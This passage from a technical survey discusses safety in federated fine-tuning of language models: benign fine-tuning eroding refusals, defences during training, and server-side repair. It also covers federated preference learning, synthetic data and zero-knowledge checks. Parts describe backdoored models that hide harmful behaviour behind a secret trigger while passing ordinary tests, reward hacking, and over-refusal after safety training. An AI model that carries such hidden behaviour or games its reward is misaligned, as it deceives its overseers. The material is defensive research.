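In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that the damage also grows with longer training. They fine-tuned three chat models on harmless data and tested them on HEx-PHI.

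| Model and task | Before training | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, database code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B, database code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, database code | 12.1% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

Performance on the task generally kept improving as safety declined. A server that watched only task accuracy would see no reason to stop.

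Federations can reach this many passes without anyone planning it. In Ye and colleagues' main experiments, the server picked each client in about 30 of the 100 rounds. If a client trained on ten batches of 16 examples each time, it used 4,800 examples, or nearly ten passes through its 500 examples. A hospital that takes part in every round would reach that number in fewer rounds. A phone that trains only once makes far fewer passes, although the shared model still trains for many steps on other phones' data.

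Training on mathematics did the most damage to safety in *Unforgotten Safety* but relatively little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The models, their earlier safety training and the tests all differed. A server therefore has to measure how much a given kind of task erodes its own model's safety, rather than rely on published results.

### Remedies that act during training

Many methods try to prevent the erosion of safety instead of repairing it afterwards. They change the individual training steps, which the clients carry out in federated training. The server can supply the program and the safety data, but it depends on the clients to use them.

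Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the aligned model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the methods tested in *Unforgotten Safety*, minimises

task loss + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

where θᵢ is a weight of the model, θᵢ,safe is its value after safety training, and Fᵢ estimates how important that weight is for safe behaviour. A larger λ holds the weights more firmly in place. The server could calculate all the values of Fᵢ beforehand from its own data.

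Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes in the model's internal representation of each training example. This suits federated LoRA well because, if the fixed base model is already aligned, the client can switch off its adapter to compute the aligned model's representation of the same text. The client doesn't need any safety examples.

*Learning to Stay Safe* varies the strength of the penalty. A risk score s between 0 and 1 sets the penalty's weight to

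β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

and the task loss gets the remaining weight, 1 − β. The score can come from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it writes an answer. The researchers fine-tuned five chat models for 20 passes on 300 harmful examples. The attack success rate was about 97% with ordinary training and between 1.7% and 9.1% with the variable penalty.

Continual learning studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and its methods often replay old examples. Dark Experience Replay (DER) keeps a small set of safety examples and the scores the aligned model gave each possible next word. During later training, it penalises the model for departing from those scores. *Unforgotten Safety* used 250 safety examples when the task was mathematics, equal to 5% of the task data. A server could send the same examples to every client.

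Projection removes the part of a training step that would harm safety. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and h the gradient of the loss on safety examples. If g · h is negative, learning the task makes the safety loss rise, and a method called A-GEM replaces g with

g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h

For example, if g = (3, −1) and h = (0, 2), then g · h = −2. The formula gives (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0), so the step no longer changes the second weight, the only one that matters for safety in this example.

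Zhang and colleagues developed another projection method after finding that safety gradients lie in a few directions, which often conflict with the directions of the task gradients. They report that one safety example is enough to estimate the main safety direction, and that their method recovers nearly all of the original alignment without harming task performance.

Averaging preserves part of the benefit of projection. If no client's gradient conflicts with the same h, their weighted mean doesn't either, because its dot product with h is the weighted mean of the clients' dot products with h. This is exact only for one small step, and a single malicious client can break it. The server could also project the combined update itself, using only the sum of the clients' updates, but this correction would be cruder because each update results from many local steps.

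The next table gives results from *Unforgotten Safety* after harmless fine-tuning. The task scores are the percentages of mathematics and programming problems the model solved.

| Method | Where it would run | ASR after mathematics | Mathematics score | ASR after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Client | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | Client | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
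| LwF | Client | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| DER | Client | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | Client | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| MagMax | Server | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

MagMax is the only method that the server could run alone, because it merges finished models. For each weight, it compares the change from the original, unaligned model after safety training with the change after the later task training. It keeps the larger change and multiplies it by a scaling factor. If safety training raised a weight by 0.3 and client training brought it back to 0.1 above the original, MagMax keeps the 0.3 and scales it. The merged model was less safe than the models trained with replay methods and lost nearly a third of the programming score.

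The choice of client-side method matters most for unaware clients, whose data may be partly harmful. When 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, the attack success rate was 2.3% with DER, 2.7% with LwF and 16.6% with A-GEM. At 20%, the rate rose to 55.6% with LwF but only to 3.5% with DER. DER is therefore the safest of the three for a federation that can't inspect its clients' data. None of them stops a malicious client, which can skip the method and train in the ordinary way, so the server still needs its own repair step.

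### What repair costs

The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024). Unlike Ye and colleagues' experiments, this study used aligned chat models, which answered fewer than 4% of harmful requests at the start. Nine honest clients trained the models on medical exam questions for about eleven rounds, and three malicious clients took part in the first five. In the last few rounds, three "alignment clients" trained on safety conversations alone. They stood in for a server that repairs the model before release.

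The attack success rate rose to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench, another list of harmful requests. It hardly changed after the malicious clients left and only honest clients were training, so excluding a malicious client late in training isn't enough. The repair then brought the rate below 10% within a few rounds.

However, the repair also made the models worse at other things. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell by up to 3% on the medical questions, the task the clients were training for, and by 20% on mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that repair significantly reduces accuracy on the target task, but for this model that loss seems modest compared with the one in mathematics.

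Ye and colleagues found no such loss when half of each honest client's data consisted of programming tasks. Without malicious clients, the model solved 17.07% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. It solved 14.63% after the attack and 17.68% after repair with Mistral's data. These scores differ by at most five of the test's 164 problems, so the repair at least did no visible harm.

Two differences might explain why one repair had much worse side effects than the other. Ye and colleagues mixed ordinary requests into the repair data, whereas Li and colleagues' alignment clients had only safety conversations. Li and colleagues also set their clients' learning rate to 0.001, 20 times the initial rate in Ye and colleagues' federation, so each step could change the model much more. To limit the side effects, a server should probably mix in ordinary data and take smaller steps, though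 neither paper tests these choices separately.

A model can also become too cautious, and general tests of helpfulness may not reveal it. *Unforgotten Safety* tested for this with three collections of safe requests that sound dangerous. After training on mathematics data that were 10% harmful, the model refused 1.3% of these requests with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.0% with LwF and 14.4% with DER. Ordinary fine-tuning had the lowest rate only because the model complied with almost everything. Still, hospital staff would notice if a model refused one in seven of their questions about overdoses or poisons.

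The server may not be able to detect these losses in performance. It can measure the model's skill at mathematics or programming with public tests, but it usually has no examples of the clients' real work. In a consortium, members could test the repaired model on records they have set aside and report only the scores.

### Behaviour that the repair data do not cover

Safety training on the server changes how the model responds to the requests in the repair data and to similar ones, and the effect often extends quite far. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on generated requests made the model safer on AdvBench, which has different requests. It is harder to repair a model that behaves badly only under conditions the server hasn't thought of.

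*Learning to Stay Safe* shows how well such behaviour can be hidden. The researchers fine-tuned chat models to refuse 150 harmful requests and to give harmful answers to another 150 that contained a secret phrase, called a trigger. They then tested each model with and without the trigger. The table shows the attack success rates for two of the models.

| Model | Before training, no trigger | After training, no trigger | After training, with trigger |
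|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0% | 3.3% | 93.3% |

The Qwen model had apparently become much safer on ordinary requests. A server operator running the usual tests would have seen no need to repair it.

Repair might not have helped anyway. If the model already refuses an ordinary harmful request with 99% probability, the loss on that example is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01, and training on it changes very little. With the trigger, the probability of a refusal might be 5% and the loss about 3, but the server can't include the trigger in its data without knowing it. The server's repair data would also look much like the first half of the attacker's data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. Training on more such examples might teach the model to separate requests with the trigger from those without it even more cleanly.

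A long repair could disturb the hidden behaviour by accident, because both kinds of behaviour depend on the same weights. Averaging the malicious update with honest ones could also weaken the hidden behaviour. But the experiments on server-side repair by Ye and colleagues, by Noh, and by Li and colleagues all measured responses to openly harmful requests, so a high safety rate after repair is not evidence that a hidden trigger is gone.

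Prevention during training worked better. With the variable penalty from *Learning to Stay Safe*, the Llama model answered 3.7% of requests unsafely when the trigger was present, and the Qwen model 13.0%. In a federation, though, the client that plants the trigger would have to apply the penalty itself.

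## Collecting clients' judgements instead of their data

In ordinary federated training, the server combines updates computed from text it can't read. It can instead produce the text itself and ask clients only to judge it. In federated preference learning, clients help the server decide which of two answers is better. With private synthetic text, they help it decide which machine-written documents most resemble their own. In both cases, the clients' data still influence the language model, but the model trains only on text the server can read and filter.

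### Learning which answers clients prefer

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, developed a method called FedBis, which has three steps:

1. Each client asks a language model its everyday questions, gets two answers to each and picks the better one. These choices stay on the device.
2. The clients jointly train a selector, a language model that reads a question with two answers and outputs "A" or "B". Each pair appears in both orders, so the selector can't simply learn to favour the first answer. The server combines the clients' selectors by federated averaging.
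3. The server's language model writes several answers to each of the server's own questions. The selector labels every pair of answers, and the server trains the language model on these labels with DPO.

A selector takes less memory to train than an ordinary reward model, which has to score the two answers separately and keep both calculations until the end of the step.

Wu and colleagues saw two weaknesses in FedBis. Clients may disagree, and the language model may learn to score well with the selector without writing better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. Their extended method, FedBiscuit, therefore trains an odd number of selectors and chooses each label by majority vote. From time to time, every client reports how well each selector predicts its choices, and the server assigns the client to a selector that fits well, while keeping the groups of clients equal in size.

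The researchers tested both methods by treating 53 human annotators of Reddit summaries as clients and training the selectors for 500 rounds, with five clients in each round. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the language model's summaries of 6,553 posts to human-written ones.

| Method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Clients train the language model itself with DPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
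| FedBis, small selector (0.5 billion weights) | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| FedBiscuit, three small selectors | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| FedBis, larger selector (2 billion weights) | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| FedBiscuit, three larger selectors | 83.8% | 91.3% |

Running DPO directly on the clients did badly or made no difference. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because DPO works best on answers similar to the model's own, and the clients' preference pairs came from elsewhere. In FedBis, the model learns from answers it has written itself.

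The benefit of several selectors is less clear. Wu and colleagues attribute FedBis's better results on summaries to the annotators' regular meetings, which kept their preferences similar. But with the larger selectors, FedBiscuit did better on the same data. On general questions, where 200 simulated clients had more varied preferences, LLaMA-2-7B beat GPT-4's answers 4.8% of the time before training, 5.3% with FedBis and 5.6% with FedBiscuit. Each figure has a margin of about 0.3 points, so the last two are hard to tell apart.

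These experiments measured the quality of answers, not their safety, and the two can conflict. If most clients prefer a direct answer to a refusal, the selector will learn that preference and pass it on. However, the server can read every labelled pair before DPO begins, so it can run a safety filter and delete or reverse any label that favours an unsafe answer. It cannot do this when clients run DPO themselves, as in FedDetox.

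FedBis doesn't remove the privacy problem, because clients still send updates to the selector, and a server might reconstruct text from those updates. The clients' choices can be sensitive too. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) identifies the label as the main source of leakage, since it reveals how an individual case ended. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a formal privacy guarantee for preferences with little loss of performance, but it covers only one record at a time. A client who contributes hundreds of preferences needs a guarantee that covers all of them together.

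### Returning scores instead of updates

Clients can reveal less by returning only scores. This requires a way to score answers locally, and *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) describes one. Each client represents a group of people, such as the respondents from one country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. The clients train a small shared model that uses a few of a group's past answers to predict how the group would answer a new question.

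On groups that took no part in training, the predictions were about 4% better than with centralised training, and the differences between groups were about the same. Srewa and colleagues also report that training converged 46% faster, after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes through the central data. But each round included six local passes, so the clients made 3,804 passes in total. The method therefore needed fewer steps on the server but may not have reduced computation.

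The same researchers used these predictors to align a language model in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025). The server's model answers a survey question, and each group compares the answer with its predicted preferences and returns a score. The server combines the scores into one reward and uses reinforcement learning to raise it. Clients send no weights during this stage.

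Clients can also build different kinds of reward models. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, each client trains its own reward model. The client subtracts its average score from each score and divides the result by its standard deviation, so strict and generous clients count equally. In an earlier version of the paper, every client downloads all the other clients' reward models, which gives participants much more to analyse than a few scores would.

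### Whose preferences win

The result depends on how the server combines the scores. Suppose ten clients score two answers from 0 to 1. Seven give answer X 0.9 and answer Y 0.6, and the other three give X 0.2 and Y 0.5.

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.69 | 0.57 | X |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.5 | Y |
| Highest score | 0.9 | 0.6 | X |

Averaging the scores selects X, which the majority prefers, although three clients strongly dislike it. Judging each option by its lowest score protects those three clients but doesn't account for how much everyone else prefers X.

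In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), the server gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. If h is the running average of a group's scores, the group's weight is proportional to

exp((1 − h) / 0.1)

With two groups scoring 0.8 and 0.6, the values are e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so the worse-served group gets 88% of the weight. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server goes back to a plain average.

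APPA improved the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging. In one test on the country surveys, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.843 for the worst-served country and 0.861 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. But for the smallest model, the lowest-score rule gave a higher average than APPA on a survey of American demographic groups (0.823 compared with 0.780). In the researchers' 2025 experiments, an earlier version of the adaptive rule had the highest average in one ranking test, but the worst-served country scored slightly higher under plain averaging (0.47 compared with 0.45).

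All of these tests used multiple-choice survey questions, and Srewa and colleagues point out that the opinions in the Pew data may be relatively easy to reconcile. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case of clients who want opposite things. They simulated 40 clients in four groups, based on whether each client preferred elementary or PhD-level explanations and whether they liked humour.

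With ten clients in each group, the opposing preferences cancelled out, and the shared reward model picked a client's preferred answer only 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. But it had still learned to recognise the differences in style. After ten training steps on each client's own data, the resulting personal models averaged 93.5% accuracy.

When the groups had 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, the shared model favoured the large groups. After 200 rounds, its accuracy was about 98% for one large group and about 10% for one small group. A server that used this model to train a chatbot would therefore usually teach it to give answers that the small group disliked. Ten personal training steps hardly helped, and average accuracy was still only 61.8%.

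Kim and colleagues corrected this by choosing clients equally from each group. Their method, FedGD, finds the groups by training several temporary models and assigning each client to the one that fits its data best. Average accuracy after ten personalisation steps rose to 92.4%. Ordinary averaging reached nearly the same accuracy, 90.6%, after 400 rounds, so the imbalance mainly slowed learning. For 34 real annotators, the gain was small, from 63.0% to 64.4%, and results differed by 7 to 9 points between individuals.

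Grouping clients also reduces privacy, because the server has to know who belongs to which group. If the groups reflect religion or politics, membership is sensitive even when the clients' preferences stay private.

### Malicious raters

When clients send updates, federated preference learning has the same weakness as other federated training. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes federated DPO as vulnerable to clients that submit malicious updates to steer the shared model. The paper also recommends monitoring the content of clients' personal adapters, but in its own design those adapters never reach the server.

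Scores leave less room for manipulation, provided the server rejects out-of-range values. Wu, Kim, Srewa and their colleagues all experimented with honest raters, but the possible effect of one dishonest client is easy to calculate. If ten clients score answers from 0 to 1, a single client can change an answer's average by at most 0.1, but under the lowest-score rule it can block any answer by giving it a 0.

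Adaptive weights can be even worse. Suppose nine honest groups in APPA each have a running average of 0.8, and a malicious group keeps its own at 0.3 by reporting low scores. The malicious group gets e⁷ / (e⁷ + 9e²), or about 94%, of the weight. The scores are far enough apart that the server wouldn't return to a plain average. The malicious group can then give high scores only to the kind of answer it wants to promote.

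FedGD has a similar problem because it counts every group equally, regardless of size. If two malicious clients out of 40 make up one of four groups, their influence rises from 5% to 25%. The server can't tell from the preferences alone whether such a group is a neglected minority or a set of attackers. FedBiscuit's equal group sizes prevent this jump in influence, but its majority vote doesn't stop a malicious client from sending an oversized update to its own selector.

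The server can at least read the answers that clients are judging. If it receives individual scores, it can include a few test pairs with one clearly unsafe answer and check which clients prefer it, but a careful attacker would recognise some of these pairs and judge them honestly. It is safer to remove, before clients vote, any answer that would be unacceptable however many of them preferred it.

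### Choosing synthetic texts by vote

Preferences help a model choose between answers, but they don't show it what clients write about. A server can learn this through Private Evolution, a method that researchers first developed for images. *PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to text:

1. The server collects candidate texts that contain nothing private, either from public sources or from a language model. It sends clients an embedding of each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
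2. Each client finds the closest candidate to each of its own texts and counts this as a vote.
3. The clients add noise to their counts, and secure aggregation gives the server only the totals.
4. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from each total and treats negative results as zero. It then draws the surviving candidates at random, in proportion to their remaining votes.
5. A language model varies the survivors by hiding random words and filling the gaps, and the next round of voting begins.

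Finally, a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, reads three of the surviving texts at a time and writes another like them. The server repeats this until it has enough text to train on.

In experiments with 1,250 simulated clients, small models trained on this text predicted the clients' words at least as well as models the clients had trained themselves with the same privacy protection. The method needed about a hundredth of the communication and a sixth of the client computation per round, and a ninth of the rounds. The server can also train a model too large for a phone, since clients never hold that model.

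However, the "private" texts in these tests came from a public web collection. Hou and colleagues note that developers often don't document what their models were trained on, so LLaMA-2's training data may have included similar pages. The model might be worse at imitating messages that are actually private.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, combined voting with DPO in a method called POPri. The server writes several texts for each prompt, and clients score each text by its average similarity to their own data. Each client scales down its vector of scores if the norm exceeds a limit, which limits the influence of any one client, even one with a lot of data. After the clients add noise, the server pairs the highest-scoring text for each prompt with a lower-scoring one and trains the generator to prefer the first. The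 generator therefore also learns from texts that the earlier method would discard.

Hou, Wang and colleagues tested POPri on new collections of parliamentary records and biology abstracts, which they started gathering in April 2023 to reduce the risk that models had already seen them. On the biology abstracts, POPri closed 68% of the gap in next-word accuracy between fully private and non-private training. Earlier synthetic-text methods closed 52%, and federated training with differential privacy closed 10%. POPri beat the earlier synthetic-text methods by about two percentage points of accuracy.

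### A vote among 1,000 clients

Suppose 1,000 clients cast one vote each, and three candidate texts receive 600, 300 and 100 votes. Each client adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.63 to each of its three counts. The standard deviation of the summed noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so for each total it is 0.63 × √1,000 ≈ 20 votes.

The server might see noisy totals of 588, 321 and 94. The noise is very unlikely to have changed their order, because the smallest gap between the true totals is 200 votes, and the noise in the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of about 28.

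Suppose five of the clients have received a new kind of fraudulent message, and the server happens to include a fourth candidate that resembles it. The candidate gets five votes, but its noisy total is below zero about 40% of the time. A candidate with no votes would have a total above five equally often, so the server can't distinguish the fraud from noise.

The threshold makes this loss nearly certain. If the server subtracts 60, which is three standard deviations, a candidate with five votes survives only about 0.3% of the time. The threshold also changes the vote shares of the candidates that survive. Without noise, the original totals would become 540, 240 and 40, and the least popular text's share would fall from 10% to 5%.

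The server could do without the threshold if there were only three candidates, but a real vote might have 10,000. If the server kept every positive total, noise would add about 80,000 false votes to the 1,000 real ones, compared with about 76 if it used the threshold. Having so many candidates also leaves fewer real votes for each, so more real votes fall below the threshold.

A larger federation can detect rarer patterns, because the noise needed to hide one client's vote doesn't grow with the number of clients. In a federation of a million, the same 0.5% of clients would cast 5,000 votes, far more than the noise.

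### Deployments at Apple and Google

In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data but does study trends on the devices of users who opt in. According to MediaPost's *Apple User Data Will Train Its AI*, Apple had found synthetic data alone ineffective and decided to compare it with these users' data.

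Apple aims to create synthetic text that reflects overall trends in longer messages without collecting any actual emails, according to its statement in TipRanks' *Apple to analyze user info to bolster AI features*. When MacStories reported on the plan, Apple had used differential privacy only to improve Genmoji, its custom emoji, and intended to extend it to its writing tools and several image features.

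How much noise a deployment needs depends on who adds it. In Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, an older description of its analytics, each device adds enough noise to protect itself before sending anything. In the example above, this would add noise of 20 to each client's count and about 632 to each total, which could easily change the order. With ten million devices, the noise on each total would be about 63,000, and the order of the three popular texts would again be clear. But a pattern on 0.5% of devices would get only 50,000 votes and could still go unnoticed.

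Hou, Wang and colleagues describe how Google trained a model for its Gboard keyboard on synthetic messages, without votes from clients, before federated training began. Google's researchers asked a language model to imagine a user of a certain age and gender and to write that person's chat messages. They based the prompt on what they already knew about the data on phones. Because clients gave no feedback, the synthetic text can be only as representative as the researchers' assumptions.

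### Readable training text and invisible minorities

Synthetic text solves several problems caused by the server's inability to see client data. Developers can run a large safety filter on the text and measure the filter's errors. They can also calculate how much each text might weaken the model's refusals, and if the finished model behaves badly, they can remove suspicious texts and train again. None of this weakens the clients' privacy guarantee.

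Malicious clients also lose much of their power, because they can't submit text or change the model's weights. They can only vote for candidates that the server has written and filtered. If each client has one vote, five malicious clients can add at most five votes to a harmful candidate, about as few as the five fraud victims could add to theirs. But this works only if every client keeps to the limit. Secure aggregation hides individual counts, so if one client cast 500 votes, the server wouldn't detect it. PrE-Text assumes that clients follow the protocol, and POPri relies on clients to scale down their own scores.

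The same limit on small groups hides rare dangers. The model won't learn how to respond to the new fraud, and the developer won't find out that it exists. Adding less noise or lowering the threshold would help, but it would also make it easier to learn that someone had received such a message. This is a serious drawback for safety, because the most important cases may affect very few people.

Minorities can also go unrepresented in the training text without anyone noticing. PrE-Text relies on the generator having a reasonable chance of writing something similar to the clients' data. If the generator writes a client's dialect poorly, no candidate will be a good match, but the client's texts will still count as votes for the closest one. The totals then appear to show support for a text that doesn't represent that client. The embeddings could make this worse if they capture a message's topic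 but not its dialect.

Synthetic text also reflects the generator's tendencies and errors. A safety-aligned generator will probably write few abusive messages or dangerous requests, even if clients' real conversations contain many. This makes the training text cleaner, but a developer who used it to decide which risks to test for would underestimate them. The experiments with PrE-Text and POPri can't show how much this matters, because they measured next-word prediction, not safety.

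The server can partly compensate by adding candidates about dangers it already suspects. In the example with 1,000 clients, a candidate needs about 100 votes to reliably pass the threshold, so the server would detect only dangers that affect at least roughly a tenth of the clients. With a million clients, it could detect dangers that affect one in 10,000, but someone would still have to think of the danger first.

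## Proving that clients followed the rules without seeing their data

PrE-Text and POPri rely on clients to respect the limits on their votes and scores. Cryptography and protected hardware can replace some of this trust by giving the server evidence that a client's input satisfies a rule, such as a limit on the size of an update, without revealing the input.

The evidence shows only that the client followed the stated rule, not that its data are harmless. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) allow for this in *Armadillo*, where the goal is that malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within a permitted range.

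### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else about the secret. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, add such proofs to secure aggregation. Each round works as follows:

1. The client rounds the numbers in its update to a small set of whole numbers.
2. It commits to each number. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the number inside, and the client can't change it later.
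3. It sends the commitments to the server with a proof that every number lies within the limit.
4. The server checks the proof and discards the client's update if the proof fails.
5. The server combines the remaining commitments and recovers only the sum.

The commitment to a number w with a secret mask r is the pair (gʷ·hʳ, gʳ). Here g and h are public values chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out a large, random exponent from the result. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so the server can compute a commitment to the sum without opening any of them. Once it has the total of the masks, it removes that total and searches for the remaining exponent, which is easy because the sum is fairly small. With the updates 5, 2 and 9 from the earlier three-client example, the server would get g¹⁶ and find 16. The second half of each pair lets the server check that the masks add up correctly.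 If they don't, it abandons the round and starts again with other clients.

The rule can also limit an update's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The client then commits to the squares as well and proves that their sum is below the square of the limit. The client still has to prove that each number is small, because the arithmetic wraps round at a very large number. If the arithmetic wrapped round at 100, an update containing only the number 10 would appear to have a squared length of 0.

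Lycklama and colleagues measured the overhead for about 262,000 numbers, the size of a rank-16 adapter for one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix.

| | Limit on each number | Limit on overall length |
|---|---|---|
| Client time, fast machine | 154 s | 157 s |
| Client time, slow machine | 477 s | 514 s |
| Data sent by each client | 51 MB | 75 MB |
| Server time per client | 19–20 s | 19–20 s |

Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, report less than 80 seconds of computation per client for 250,000 numbers.

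A rank-8 adapter for the whole of Llama-2-7B, with two adapted matrices in each of the 32 layers, has about 4.2 million weights, 16 times as many as in the table. RoFL's computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a fast client would need about 41 minutes and would send 816 MB in every round, which a hospital could manage but most phones couldn't.

Random checks save much of the computing time. Since the client can't change its commitments, the server can wait until it has them and then ask for proofs about a random selection of the numbers. If 0.5% of the numbers break the limit, a selection of 3,700 has about a one in 100 million chance (0.995³⁷⁰⁰) of missing all of them. This cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds, although the amount of data stayed the same. Random checks don't work for the limit on overall length, because a single oversized number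 could make the sum wrap round.

Lycklama and colleagues also trained a small text generator with 818,000 weights on Shakespeare. Random checks raised the computing time per round from 881 to 1,114 seconds, while accuracy stayed at 57%. Reported proving times are much shorter for later protocols, so proving time is becoming less of an obstacle for limits of this kind.

The protocols also differ in how they deal with a client that cheats. In RoFL, the server must abandon the round if the masks are inconsistent, so a malicious client can waste everyone's work in that round. *EIFFeL* (2021) describes a system that removes invalid updates and can enforce any rule, not just a size limit. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, it trained a model to recognise handwritten digits as accurately as it would have without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per iteration. But according to Ma and colleagues,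 each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients.

Armadillo removes malicious clients' contributions with three exchanges of messages per sum, however many clients take part. The version of ACORN that can do the same needs 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 clients, and the server must wait for slow devices in each exchange. Armadillo protects privacy only if the server follows the protocol, and its tests assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious.

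### What a size limit prevents

Suppose 100 clients take part in every round, the server weights them equally, and no update may be longer than 1. Three malicious clients can then move the average by at most 3 × 1/100 = 0.03 per round. If they push in the same direction for 100 rounds, they can move the model by up to 3. Without the limit, one client could move it that far in a single round by sending an update of length 300.

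The 97 honest clients can together move the average by up to 0.97 per round, but their updates partly cancel out, whereas the malicious clients' updates needn't. The calculation also assumes that every client's update has equal weight. Under FedAvg, a client could increase its influence by claiming to have more data, so the limit should apply to the update after weighting.

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on the size of client updates, using image classifiers. The attacker tried to make the model mislabel certain pictures, for example by labeling sevens as ones. Without a limit, a single client could do this in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, depending on the task. A suitable limit prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to it.

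A client that took part in every round could still succeed if it targeted rare pictures. The attack worked half the time after 75 rounds for sevens written in the European style, and after 500 rounds for photographs of one airline's planes. Attacks on common pictures succeeded less than 10% of the time under the same limit. Honest clients have plenty of ordinary sevens, so their updates correct the model's mistakes on those, but they have few examples that would correct mistakes on rare pictures. Adding an artificial mark to common pictures made attacks on them work like attacks on rare ones.

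This is a problem for language models because an attacker can choose a secret phrase that no honest client uses. Requests for dangerous help are probably also rare in most clients' data, so honest training may do little to restore the model's refusals. Li, Ngai and colleagues similarly found that harmful answers persisted after the malicious clients had left.

The limit also needs adjusting during training. Honest updates usually shrink as the model improves, so a fixed limit gives attackers more room over time. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median length that clients report, so the server learns only the length of each update. False reports have little effect on the median as long as most clients are honest. With this limit, an attacker that manipulated its update did only somewhat better than one that trained normally on bad data. A size limit can't do much about training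 on bad data, because the resulting updates can be within the limit.

### IndexGuard: comparing where updates change

A server can learn more about an update than its size without seeing its values. In the method of Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, each client sends a list of the K positions in its adapter where the weights changed most. The server measures how much two clients' lists overlap:

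overlap = (number of positions on both lists) / K

If K is 4 and two clients send {1, 2, 5, 9} and {1, 2, 5, 7}, they share three of four entries, so their overlap is 3/4. The server groups clients with similar lists and looks for a smaller group whose members are unusually similar. It excludes that group, and the remaining clients combine their updates by secure aggregation.

The method is designed for malicious clients that train the model to react to the same hidden trigger. Dogani and colleagues expect these clients to change many of the same weights as a result, while honest clients' lists vary with their data. In one test with 30 clients, nine of them malicious, the overlap between two clients' lists was 0.28 to 0.41 when both were malicious and 0.20 to 0.29 when only one was. The differences between individual pairs are small, so the server has to compare whole groups.

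In the main tests, six of 30 clients were malicious and had planted the trigger in 5% of their examples. IndexGuard classified between 98.2% and 100% of clients correctly, depending on the type of trigger and the task. It made no mistakes on the two tasks with triggers that made a chat model give toxic answers. With 100 clients, it classified between 95.4% and 98.6% of them correctly on news articles. Excluding clients also removed their good data, which lowered the model's accuracy on the news task from 69.0% to 65.1%. The lists added less than 0.2% to the time each round took.

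The results were worse when clients lied. Dogani and colleagues simulated malicious clients that mixed positions from an honest update into their lists. When these lists looked most honest, the detection score (AUC) was 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In this setting, without any defence, the trigger worked 55.1% of the time after ten rounds, compared with 82.4% when the lists were easiest to detect. Dogani and colleagues conclude that an attacker must choose between hiding and doing damage. It isn't clear why this would hold, since changing the list doesn't change the update, and a trigger that works 55.1% of the time is still a serious failure.

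A zero-knowledge proof can show that the list corresponds to the client's actual update. The prototype took 4.02 seconds to produce a proof and 0.86 seconds to check it, but it covered an update of only 32 numbers. Dogani and colleagues also point out that such a proof doesn't guarantee clean training data.

The positions may reveal something about a client's data. Clients can disguise them with a secret code they share, which leaves the overlaps unchanged. But the server can undo the disguise if one client gives it the code. IndexGuard also assumes that malicious clients are a minority. The experiments don't cover unaware clients, whose harmful data would have no common trigger to identify them.

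### Proving a whole filtering or training run

A stronger proof would show that a client had run the required safety filter and trained only on the examples that passed. It would have to link those examples to the client's update, because a client that proved only the filtering could filter one dataset and train on another.

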